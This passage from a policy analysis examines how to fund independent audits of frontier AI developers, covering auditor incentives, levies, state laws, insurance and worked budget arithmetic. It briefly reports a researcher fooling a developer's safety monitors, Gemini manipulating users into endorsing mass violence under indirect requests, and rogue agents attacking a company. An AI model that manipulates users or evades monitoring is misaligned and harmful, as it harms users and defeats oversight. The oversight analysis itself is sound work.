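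When the government pays for audits, officials can choose an auditor without asking the developer. A state can also do the testing itself, as Britain does. However, an agency's budget depends on politicians, so an auditor paid by the state may be less willing to criticize ministers than companies. Public pay scales also make it hard to compete with developers for staff.

An insurer that covers a developer, or a business that relies on its models, loses money if it underestimates the risk. This gives the insurer a reason no other payer has to want an accurate audit. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* quotes Brundage saying that "insurance moves fast". The AI Underwriting Company already writes standards for the businesses it insures, but no insurer has yet risked large sums on a frontier developer's safety.

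### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether the way auditors are paid changes what they report comes from Indian factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, where the state required plants with a high potential for pollution to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions into air and water and sent the readings to the regulator, which could fine the plant or shut it down.

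The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 under the existing system and assigned the other 233 at random to a new one, which changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent technical teams returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and took the same readings again.
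- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, as one would expect if they were writing down passing numbers instead of real measurements.

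Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time. They reported truthfully on plants assigned to them at random but still made false reports in favor of plants that had hired them. Because the same people used the same instruments in both groups, this is strong evidence that the payment system caused the false reports.

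The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of regulatory action once the regulator knew their true emissions. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

### What carries over to six developers

The finding about auditors applies to AI better than the finding about pollution does, because an AI evaluator who wants another contract is in much the same position as a Gujarati auditor who wanted more work from factories. Random assignment would remove most of what a paid auditor loses by being candid, because the developer could no longer decide who gets next year's work.

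Random assignment is harder with so few companies and auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of auditors, whereas only six companies signed the White House accord, and perhaps three or four outside groups could do a deep audit of any of them. If three groups qualified and one were drawn at random each year, the same auditor would return to a given developer about every third year. Some groups would also have to sit out a draw because their staff had recently worked for the developer. Random assignment would still be worthwhile, but auditors and developers would know each other far better than they did in Gujarat and could do each other favours outside the audit.

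AI audits are also harder to re-check than audits of chimney emissions. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the two readings, but no instrument measures whether a model would betray its developer, and two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about it. A funder could instead re-check the parts of an audit that have a right answer: whether the auditor read the logs it claimed to have sampled, whether its test scores are the same on a second run, and whether a violation that someone planted in the data appears in the report.

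Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because the regulator could act on accurate readings. The White House accord carries no penalties, so an accurate audit under it might change only public opinion. The plants also could not turn an auditor away, but an AI developer can. If auditors were assigned at random and developers had no legal duty to admit them, a developer could refuse each one until it was assigned an auditor it liked.

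The experiment also tested its changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without re-checks, or re-checks without random assignment. Until someone measures their effects separately, the cautious course is to copy as much of the package as possible.

### Enron and a levy on listed companies

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen's clients left.

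Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can discipline them. A levy on listed companies and brokers covers its budget, and the larger ones pay most of it. Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors, through a committee of independent directors. The levy funds only the oversight of auditors, which costs far less than funding every audit.

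AI could adopt the same division. Developers would go on paying Accenture or Apollo, and a levy would pay for a small body to repeat some of the audits. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the AI policy researcher Keller Scholl doubts that auditors have enough to fear under the accounting model. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying another big accounting firm because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000. AI has even fewer audit firms, so a levy-funded inspector would find it just as awkward to close one.

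### Paying auditors for what they catch

A neutral payer still has to decide what to reward. Paying auditors a bonus for each unsafe developer they catch can fail, even though it gives them a reason to look hard. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) show how in *Both Eyes Open*, using an evolutionary game. In this kind of game, many players each follow a strategy and tend to copy whoever is earning more, so successful strategies spread.

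In this model, developers race to build better AI. Skipping safety work makes a developer faster, but it risks a disaster, and a penalty if an auditor catches the developer. Auditors can be careful or lax, and careful auditing costs more but finds more. Some developers always do the safety work, some always skip it, and others do it only when their auditor is careful.

The researchers compare two ways for a government to reward auditors. "Bounty incentives" pay an auditor only when it catches an unsafe developer. "Vigilant incentives" pay every auditor except those that missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

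A simplified example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose the reward is $1 million and careful auditing costs an extra $300,000. A careful auditor catches an unsafe developer 80% of the time, a lax auditor does so 20% of the time, and the government discovers every miss. The table gives the auditor's expected reward minus any extra cost.

| Developers the auditor faces | Bounty, careful | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, lax |
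|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cut corners | $500,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Adapt to the auditor | −$300,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 | $200,000 |
| Always safe | −$300,000 | $0 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |

A bounty for finding violations works when developers cut corners regardless of how careful their auditor is, because careful auditors then catch more violations and earn more. It backfires when developers adapt to their auditor. They behave well under a careful auditor, who finds nothing and earns nothing, but cut corners under a lax one, who still finds a few violations and earns the bounty. Careful auditors go out of business or become lax, and adaptive developers then cut corners nearly all the time.

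Vigilant incentives reverse this. A careful auditor whose presence keeps a developer honest still gets paid, and a lax one usually loses the reward. These incentives are less useful once every developer is safe regardless, because a lax auditor then saves $300,000 and nothing goes wrong. Auditors may become less careful until some developers notice and start cutting corners again. A government should therefore expect to keep the incentives in place even in years when nothing goes wrong and they look like a waste of money.

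On these figures, a careful auditor facing adaptive developers earns more than a lax one only if the government discovers more than 37.5% of the misses. If it discovers only a quarter, the lax auditor earns $800,000 on average and the careful one $700,000. In Gujarat, re-checks looked for misses directly. Without re-checks in AI, the government might learn of a miss only from an accident.

Frontier developers seem likely to adapt to their auditors. They know months ahead which auditor is coming, they negotiate what it will see, and they can judge from its past reports how thoroughly it searches. This is a reason not to pay an embedded auditor per finding. Bounties suit outsiders whom the developer can't identify in advance, such as independent researchers who report flaws in a public model.

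### A levy in numbers

Suppose a law charged large developers 0.1% of their revenue to pay for audits. A company with revenue of $50 billion would owe $50 million a year.

At Brundage and colleagues' rough audit prices, $5 million of that might pay for a continuous audit at AAL-3, the level at which an auditor could detect most concealment. Another $20 million would buy 20 audits at AAL-2, leaving half the money. Few companies would notice the cost, which is at most a quarter of what Anthropic expects to spend on evaluation capacity in an average year.

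Qualified auditors are scarcer than the money to pay them. An organisation of METR's size costs roughly $16 million a year, so $50 million would support about three. A levy raising that much from each of three companies would support nine, but nobody could staff that many. The levy should start lower and rise, or its early surplus should go into training and reserves. Otherwise it may only raise the salaries of the same few hundred people.

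In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a levy of 0.05% on companies' capital spending on general-purpose AI, paid into an AI Assessment Fund. A company that invests $19 billion would pay about $10 million, and one that invests $100 billion would pay $50 million. They say these amounts are in the same range as the audit fees that S&P 500 companies pay.

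A start-up that raises billions from investors but has nothing to sell would pay almost nothing under a revenue levy, however powerful its models. A levy on capital spending would apply to it if it built its own data centres, but might miss a developer that rented all its chips. A levy on total spending on computing power, owned or rented, would cover both companies, though each would have to let someone check the figure.

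Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, partly because competitors who pool money can run into antitrust law. Industry and civil society would advise it. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, set the qualifications and approve the methods. It would replace a company's assessors after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. Assessors could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

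The proposal is weakest at the start, when the developers' own Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the first money. A fund that depends on its members' consent can do little to a member that retaliates except publish the fact. Legislation would fix that. Brundage, Anthropic and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, have all spoken in favour of pooled money. Siegel-Singh wants governments to contribute as well as companies.

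### What the law requires

No federal law yet requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license IVOs, the private bodies that check developers against set outcomes. Each very large developer would have to retain an IVO to assess continuously whether its safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

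Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer could retain the licensed independent verification organization (IVO) "of its choice". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that "very large" means more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the previous three years. The bill tells a new Under Secretary of Commerce to write the rules on conflicts of interest and funding transparency, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The system could therefore be strict or lenient, depending on how those rules are written.

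The bill's prospects are uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. According to Trahan's office, the bill would also move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which has left the shape of any AI legislation unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

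Illinois has the firmest audit requirement. SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require this. The requirement will create steady demand for auditors that doesn't depend on developers' goodwill.

California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, requires a state agency to decide which auditors qualify as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant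 to, but not conclusive of," the case.

Starting in 2029, the other law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state AI laws. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who held material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit within the past 12 months. The restriction on assigning people would affect evaluators more than accountants, because so many evaluators come from developers.

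An earlier version of SB 813 offered developers protection from lawsuits if they met an approved body's standards, but lawmakers cut the bill back before it passed. BSA, the software industry's lobby group, welcomed the removal of a proposed state commission and its minimum standards from the bill, but still called a California system for IVOs premature. Newsom then ordered officials to speed up the criteria for IVOs, which are now due by 1 May 2027, and asked experts to advise whether IVOs should work inside frontier developers.

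Connecticut passed a pilot this spring that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers can volunteer for certification, which the Institute for Law & AI says would help them in court but not shield them completely. Virginia has ordered a study.

Only Illinois has passed a law that makes the audit compulsory. The payment rule in California's law forbids obvious bribes, but it doesn't address the less obvious problem that a developer can hire a different auditor the next year.

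### Should developers pick their own referees?

Supporters of IVOs argue that legislators can say what outcome they want, such as a model that can't help someone build a biological weapon, but that government is too slow to keep the tests up to date. IVOs, which would be licensed private bodies, would compete to devise better tests. The system would separate the company that builds a model, the body that tests it and the government that decides what counts as safe.

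Fathom, the nonprofit that has done most to promote independent verification organizations (IVOs), says they should test the models themselves. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published by Fathom, compares this to crash-testing a car instead of inspecting the manufacturer's paperwork. Fathom thinks participation should be compulsory where the danger is catastrophic and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Companies would join the voluntary part to gain an advantage with customers, clearer legal duties and access to insurance.

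Scholl responds by pointing to the record of the credit-rating agencies. Before 2008, banks bundled loans into bonds and paid an agency to rate them. If an analyst would not give a bundle the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. Governments had certified these agencies too. Any penalty would come years later and would not threaten an agency's survival, but losing a customer reduced its market share immediately.

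The comparison is useful because it shows a problem with competition among IVOs, the feature that advocates like best. Competition would push IVOs to improve their tests, but also to be quicker, cheaper and easier to please, and the developer, as the customer, decides which of these matters. Licensing can remove the worst firms, but developers would still be free to avoid the strictest of those that remain.

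Fathom has recognised part of the problem. It criticised OpenAI's proposal to let developers retain their own auditors instead of using government-licensed bodies that are subject to rules on financial independence. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep the labs happy. Fathom also concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than compulsory audits. Yet the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom helped to draft, lets developers choose among licensed bodies.

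Changing one clause would address much of Scholl's objection. The government could keep licensing several IVOs but assign them to developers itself, by lottery or rotation, with fees paid from a common pool. The IVOs could still compete on quality, as judged by the licensing authority. This system would take longer to set up, and the authority would be accountable for assigning a poor auditor. Those drawbacks seem acceptable for catastrophic risks. For lesser risks, such as a chatbot giving bad refund advice, letting the company choose its auditor is probably good enough.

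Compulsory audits also have drawbacks. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Staff may speak less freely to an evaluator the law requires than to one their company invited. METR's more open arrangement with Anthropic could get worse if it became a yearly legal exercise, so a good law would set a minimum standard and leave room for deeper voluntary work.

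### Putting an insurer's money at risk

The Institute for Law & AI would replace auditors hired by developers with compulsory liability insurance. A developer could operate only if an insurer agreed to cover the harm it might cause. An insurer that was too lenient with a dangerous developer would have to pay for the resulting harm out of its own capital, while one that exaggerated the danger would lose the business to a rival. Insurers would therefore have a financial reason to hire good auditors without being told to.

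The idea has a precedent in boiler insurance. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie trace the TÜV organisations, which now inspect cars and medical devices, back to that association. Boilers were well suited to insurance because there were thousands of them, they failed one at a time, and each explosion did limited damage.

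An AI catastrophe would break all of those conditions. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The insurer's expected payout is $1 million a year, while the expected damage is $100 million. An audit programme that cost $3 million and halved the risk would save everyone else nearly $50 million but the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would decline to pay for it. Raising the coverage limit would help, but no insurer could honour a promise to pay $100 billion.

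One flaw in a widely used model could also harm thousands of businesses on the same day, and an insurer that covered many of them could fail. Insurers have no long record of past accidents from which to set prices, which is one reason some now exclude AI altogether. If nobody can win a lawsuit against a developer, its insurer has no claims to pay and no reason to check the developer, so Koivula and Tlaie argue that clear liability laws have to come with the insurance.

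Frontier developers could partly solve this problem by sharing liability, as the owners of American nuclear reactors do. Each reactor's owner buys private insurance up to a limit, and the owners of all the reactors share the cost of damage above it, up to a second limit. Every owner therefore has a stake in how carefully the others behave. Sharing liability might make developers more supportive of strict audits of their rivals.

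Insurance looks strongest as a way to pay for audits when losses are frequent and moderate, such as when an agent deletes a customer's records, because insurers will quickly collect data on these losses and can price them. A pool or a government remains the better payer for audits aimed at rare, enormous losses, because neither has to recover the cost of an audit through lower claims.

### What donors should pay for afterwards

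If an audit is compulsory, a donor who pays for it could add almost nothing, because a developer or a pool would have had to pay anyway. The donor would do better to fund work that neither has much reason to pay for.

**Standards** come first because the deadlines are close. California has to publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027, and SB 813 directs the agency to consider existing standards from outside groups. A few hundred thousand dollars for a good draft on conflicts of interest or log sampling could shape thousands of audits that others will pay for. Developers will also submit drafts, and they can afford more staff to write them.

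A similar argument applies to *training*. No auditor wants to spend two years teaching someone whom a developer will then hire, so the market will train too few people. A donor could pay for fellowships on condition that the fellows work for an evaluator or a public body for a set time afterwards. Illinois's first compulsory audits are little more than a year away, and a fellow who starts in 2027 would be useful for them.

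New auditors also need money before they have clients. California will ask for an applicant's methods, staff qualifications and security practices before it designates an IVO, and the auditor earns no fees until a developer signs a contract. A start-up grant of $2 million could cover its costs until then. Without such grants, large consultancies that can afford to wait may take the market, and some of them will already be selling other services to the developers. The grant should end on a fixed date so that the new auditor doesn't depend on it.

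Re-checks are the best use of donations if no levy pays for them. A developer has little reason to buy a second opinion on a favourable report, and its auditor has even less. If each re-check costs $250,000, a quarter of the price of a $1 million audit, a donor with $3 million a year could pay for 12. That would cover every AAL-2 audit of six developers if each had two a year. A smaller budget could cover a random half of them. The donor should choose which audits to repeat and tell nobody beforehand.

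Until the laws take effect, some audits still need donors, particularly those no developer would commission, such as a check on whether a company kept a promise it wants people to forget. A grant for these audits can include a clause that moves any unspent money to training or re-checks when a levy starts.

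## Dividing a budget, with worked numbers

Suppose a funder has $10 million to divide between developers' safety teams and independent auditors. One calculation estimates how much extra work the money would buy on each side, and a second estimates how often that work would get a serious flaw fixed. The inputs below are illustrative, and a funder should substitute its own estimates of existing spending, displacement and absorption.

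### How much work the money adds

Let x be the amount given to developers and y the amount given to auditors, in millions of dollars, so that x + y = 10. The value of a split is

A·ln(S + (1 − d)x) + B·ln(T + ky).

S is existing spending on safety work inside developers, and T is existing spending on auditing. Displacement, d, reduces what a grant adds at a developer, and absorption, k, is the share of a grant that auditors can turn into work. A and B measure how much developers' safety work and auditing matter, respectively. If A/B is 8, a 1% increase in developers' safety work is worth about as much as an 8% increase in auditing.

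With the natural logarithm, ln, every doubling of spending adds the same value, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect this in a field with many separate problems. If the problems range from easy to extremely hard, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average, people solve the easy ones first and must roughly double the total resources spent to solve each further batch of similar value.

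The approximation is weakest early and late in a field's development, and independent auditing is still early. An AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million, and half an audit may be worth nothing. The formula is therefore more reliable for comparing large programmes than for deciding whether to fund a particular audit.

In this example, S = 200, T = 20, d = 0.5 and k = 0.5. One more dollar adds A(1 − d)/(S + (1 − d)x) at a developer and Bk/(T + ky) at an auditor. The funder can find the two switching points by comparing these amounts when the whole budget goes to the developer and when it all goes to the auditor.

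If auditors get everything, x = 0 and y = 10. Moving a dollar to developers would add 0.5A/200, or 0.0025A. Leaving it with auditors adds 0.5B/25, or 0.02B, which is more if A/B is below 8.

If developers get everything, x = 10 and y = 0. The last dollar adds 0.5A/205 at the developer and would add 0.5B/20 at an auditor, so developers should keep it if A/B is above 10.25.

A funder should split the money only if its A/B falls between these points. At A/B = 9, the best split is $5 million each. The table shows how the switching points move when the facts change.

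| Situation | d | k | All to auditors if A/B is below | All to developers if A/B is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 10.3 |
| Developers refuse auditors access | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| The grant buys work the developer would not do | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 5.8 |

When developers refuse access, auditors can use only $500,000 of the $10 million, and auditing has to matter about as much as all developers' safety work to justify the grant. This slightly undervalues the grant to auditors, because they may still have the other $9.5 million when access improves. The formula treats developers more favorably, because it counts displaced money as worthless even though that money could do harm if the developer spends it on making models more powerful.

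A funder who isn't sure about displacement should try a range of values. For d from 0.3 to 0.7, the switching points run from about 5.7 to 17. A funder who estimates A/B at 3 can give everything to auditors without knowing d more precisely, while one who estimates it at 10 needs to find out more about the developer.

### Why a small funder should pick a side

A smaller budget narrows the range in which splitting makes sense. For a $500,000 grant in the starting case, splitting makes sense only when A/B is between 9.9 and 10.0. A funder would need to know A/B to within about 1% to justify splitting, and nobody knows it that precisely.

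This is an example of a general result in *The one charity theorem*. A small gift barely changes how useful the next dollar is to any recipient, so the best recipient for the first dollar is also the best for the last. The paper also argues that an unsure donor should act on their best guess about each recipient rather than hedge, because that guess already accounts for the uncertainty.

Snowden (2019) considers donors who would split their money to avoid the risk of achieving nothing. Snowden argues that people may reasonably be cautious with their own welfare, but should do the most good they can expect to do when a choice affects others. The better reasons for splitting apply mostly to large grantmakers.

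The theorem has exceptions. A small recipient may need only $60,000 to finish a project, after which more money does much less. A gift can also matter because it reaches a threshold, such as the full price of an audit, though the donor has to be able to predict the threshold. These are reasons to support several small auditors, but they rarely justify dividing a small budget between auditors and developers, because either group as a whole can absorb the money without much change in its returns.

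Giving everything to the wrong side loses more of the gain than splitting the budget equally. In the starting case, with A = 5 and B = 1, the formula gives a gain of 0.223 if all $10 million goes to auditors, 0.180 if the funder divides it equally and 0.123 if it all goes to developers. The equal split therefore loses about a fifth of the gain from funding only auditors. Even at A/B = 9, where an equal split is best, it is only about 3% better than giving everything to one side.

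The field as a whole still needs both developers' safety work and auditing. At A/B = 5, with no displacement or hiring limits, someone dividing the field's current $220 million would put about $183 million into developers' safety work and $37 million into auditing. Auditors have only $20 million in the starting case, so the next grants should go to them. Four funders could each be right to give auditors $10 million. Those grants would raise effective spending on auditing to $40 million, and a fifth funder should then give about $8.3 million of its $10 million to developers.

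That only works if the funders tell each other what they are doing. Ten funders who use the same formula and the same outdated value of T would all give to auditors, and the last few grants would do little good.

A field with several large funders can also correct one funder's mistakes. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, admits that it was slow to recognise the growing value of technical safety work and says it was glad that a smaller fund had been supporting that work. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that when a grantee depends on one grantmaker, a single programme officer's judgement can decide whether it survives. Lewars has heard organisations ask in strategy meetings what Coefficient Giving would think.

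With more funders, two may unknowingly pay for the same thing, and the most optimistic may back a harmful project that all the others turned down. Lewars therefore favours a handful of large funders who share information. Lewars discloses running an advisory firm and a fund that could benefit if donors spread their money. Still, the argument is consistent with the arithmetic, since each funder can specialise, provided they don't all rely on the same estimate of A/B.

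### Whether a finding changes anything

More auditing work is useless if nobody acts on the findings. Suppose a developer's system has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw that would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 20 units before anyone looks for it.

The internal safety team would find the flaw 60% of the time. A grant raises that to 65%, after allowing for displacement, and managers act on a finding with probability 0.7. The grant is worth

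0.20 × 100 × (0.65 − 0.60) × 0.7 = 0.7 units.

The same money could pay an auditor who finds 30% of the flaws that insiders miss. Insiders miss 40%, so the auditor catches an extra 12%. A developer is less likely to act on an outsider's finding, so let the chance be 0.5. The grant is worth

0.20 × 100 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 1.2 units.

If the auditor can't publish, the developer can quietly ignore the finding, and the chance of action might fall to 0.2. The audit grant is then worth 0.48 units, less than the internal grant. On these figures, the auditor is the better choice only if the chance of action is above 0.29. A funder can use that threshold when negotiating publication rights.

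The case for funding the auditor is also stronger when the internal team is weak. If that team already found 80% of serious flaws, the value of the auditor's grant would fall to 0.6 units, while a grant that raised the team's rate from 80% to 85% would still be worth 0.7.

There is some evidence that companies act on outside findings. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a test by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, which found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when somebody made it directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The outside work led Google to do more of its own rather than displacing it. This is one success, reported by a funder explaining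 why it supports FAR.AI, so it doesn't establish how often companies act.

The chance that a company acts on audit findings may rise soon. Under the White House accord, a board committee should make sure that the company fixes the problems its internal and external auditors identify, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But the accord carries no penalties, so a funder should wait to see a committee make a company fix a problem before using a higher probability.

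Both calculations use B, which measures how much auditing matters. If the chance of action falls from 0.5 to 0.2, B falls to two-fifths of its old value, so A/B rises by a factor of 2.5. A funder who had put A/B at 4 would now put it at 10. In the starting case, its best split would change from giving auditors all $10 million to giving them about $900,000. Publication rights can therefore matter as much as access.

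### What the numbers leave out

**Deterrence** strengthens the case for funding auditors. A developer that expects an audit may fix a flaw before an auditor finds it, and the calculation leaves out this benefit. If the prospect of an audit lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 20% to 18%, the auditor's grant is worth about 2.2 units instead of 1.2, even though the auditor finds slightly fewer flaws.

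With a small budget, re-checking a few important records, chosen partly at random, can discourage cheating across all the records. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes treating oversight as a game in which a defender with limited resources commits to a plan for checking and an attacker then chooses where to cheat. Its example is a person who corrupts a model's training data, but the same reasoning applies to a company deciding which safety step to skip.

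The risk of **false reassurance** is a reason to give developers more of the budget, or at least to give weak auditors less. Suppose an outside audit makes the internal team relax, and the share of flaws the team finds drops from 60% to 55%. The auditor's grant then falls to 0.65 units, just below the internal team's. A company may also work on whatever its outside assessors can justify to their audience, as Redwood Research warns, and neglect greater dangers.

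A weak rule can have a similar effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets safety requirements for a company that builds a general-purpose AI model, a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, or both. A weak requirement on the specialist can leave the final product less safe than no requirement would. The analysis covers product rules, so it can only suggest what a lenient audit standard might do.

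Better tests help, but they don't remove the problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which funders send more money to companies whose models score well. Keeping the test material private narrowed the gap between scores and what users experienced on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few. The paper presents the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. Funders could make a habit of checking whether good audit results match what users later report.

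**Trust between rivals** favours auditors, and could easily outweigh everything else. The calculation gives no value to an audit that finds nothing wrong, but such an audit may let a competitor believe a developer's promise and make one in return. If an audit had a 2% chance of enabling a deal that avoided 100 units of harm, that alone would be worth 2 units. But rivals would need at least AAL-3 to rule out hidden training runs, and few funders can pay for several years of audits at that level. A small donor should give this benefit little weight unless its grant helps develop the methods for such audits.

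**Shared errors** make auditors less useful, because outsiders who use the same tests and hold the same assumptions as insiders will miss the same flaws. The auditor in the example must find at least 17.5% of the flaws insiders miss for its grant to be worth as much as the internal grant. If it finds only 15%, its grant is worth 0.6 units.

Gyges (2026) flatly answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, partly because of social ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges's conclusion is too strong if it means that METR can't find anything new, since METR's researcher fooled Anthropic's monitors. But a funder who already supports METR gains more from a second auditor with a different background than from a second team of similar people. Anthropic's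 *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions early talks with Hugging Face, which learned about rogue agents when they attacked it.

### A small foundation

A foundation with $500,000 a year should give all of it to either developers or auditors. If it estimates A/B at 7, it should choose auditors and look for one that can start work soon. METR is a poor fit for this grant because it needs researchers more than money.

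Smaller funders offer better examples. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, directed more than $1 million to five frontier AI projects in the first half of 2026. It gave $500,000 to FAR.AI for manipulation tests that the European AI Office can use, and $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force on the same subject. The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard comparing test results across companies. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has adopted the coalition's data format. Grants of this size can make up most of a project's budget, so the case for giving everything to one recipient no longer holds.

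A small foundation can also take risks that bigger funders avoid. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that small donors should start new projects now and leave larger funders to expand the successful ones. According to the post, good projects often wait three to six months for a decision from large funders. Its author, who works on AI safety communications, is more confident about the direction of the effect than its size. Still, an evaluator that needs a security engineer before an embedded assignment starts can't wait six months.

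The foundation should switch its grant from the auditor to the developer if the developer's safety team shows it a project that managers have already rejected and agrees to let a certifier check the spending. Displacement might then be 0.1, which lowers the switching point for a $500,000 grant to about 5.5. A foundation that puts A/B at 7 would give the whole amount to the developer. The foundation should also switch if its auditor loses access or the right to publish, unless another auditor can do the work under better terms.

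### A government

A government may have enough money to split between developers and auditors. With $100 million and the starting values, the switching points are A/B = 2.9 and A/B = 12.5. At A/B = 5, the best division is $50 million each. That result depends on treating the government as a large donor, which leaves out its main advantage.

A government can change the inputs by law. If it requires a developer to fix what an auditor finds, and this raises the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.9, the auditor's grant in the second calculation is worth 2.16 units. That increase in value alone exceeds the value of the internal grant. A government can also order a company to open its records, which may raise k much more than another payment to the auditor would.

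Developers don't necessarily need public money to do more safety work. In Tsoy's model of commercial investment, auditing and fines increase safety spending without additional funds, although they might slow the adoption of AI. A government could therefore spend most of its $100 million on auditors and enforcement staff, and use rules to make developers pay for their own safety work. Any money for developers should depend on certified results, like the conditional subsidies that performed well in the race model.

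A government may not be able to hire fast enough to spend that much at once. Founders Pledge describes CAISI, the UK institute and the European AI Office as small teams that need outside expertise to carry out their basic duties. A government that can fill only 40 of 100 posts should start with a smaller programme and contract with several auditors while it recruits. It should write a strict standard before making audits compulsory, because a weak standard may produce false reassurance nationwide.

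A government should change its split if courts or legislators take away its right to demand access or repairs. Its auditors would then be in the same position as private ones, and conditional payments to developers would become relatively more useful. Once a law makes audits compulsory, as Illinois's will from 2028, public money should move from ordinary audits to re-checks and inspection.

### A donor whose wealth is developer stock

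Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 on 18 November, and they opened at $111.50 the next day. They closed at $87.64 on 23 November, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). At that price, an Anthropic employee who wanted to give away $10 million in shares would need to give about 114,000. At the $111.50 opening price, the same shares would have been worth $12.7 million.

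KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until next spring. The co-founders may have to wait up to a year after the IPO. Their 80% pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic's filing describes such pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so an auditor shouldn't hire anyone based on one.

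The employee's shares also create a conflict of interest whether the money goes to developers or auditors, and METR would refuse it anyway. The employee could best avoid the conflict by giving nothing to Anthropic's own safety team and funding auditing through people who choose the recipients without the employee's advice. This money is easier to give to training, standards and public testing centres than to an audit of Anthropic.

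Anthropic's matching programme changes the calculation. Canelakes reports that the company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer staff. With the larger match, $10 million becomes $40 million and the switching points move to 5 and 11. A donor who estimates A/B at 6 should give everything to auditors with $10 million, but with $40 million the best division is about $28.6 million for auditors and $11.4 million for developers. The developers' portion could go to safety work at a company whose stock the donor doesn't own. The matched shares come from Anthropic, so an auditor that refuses company money has a reason to refuse them too.

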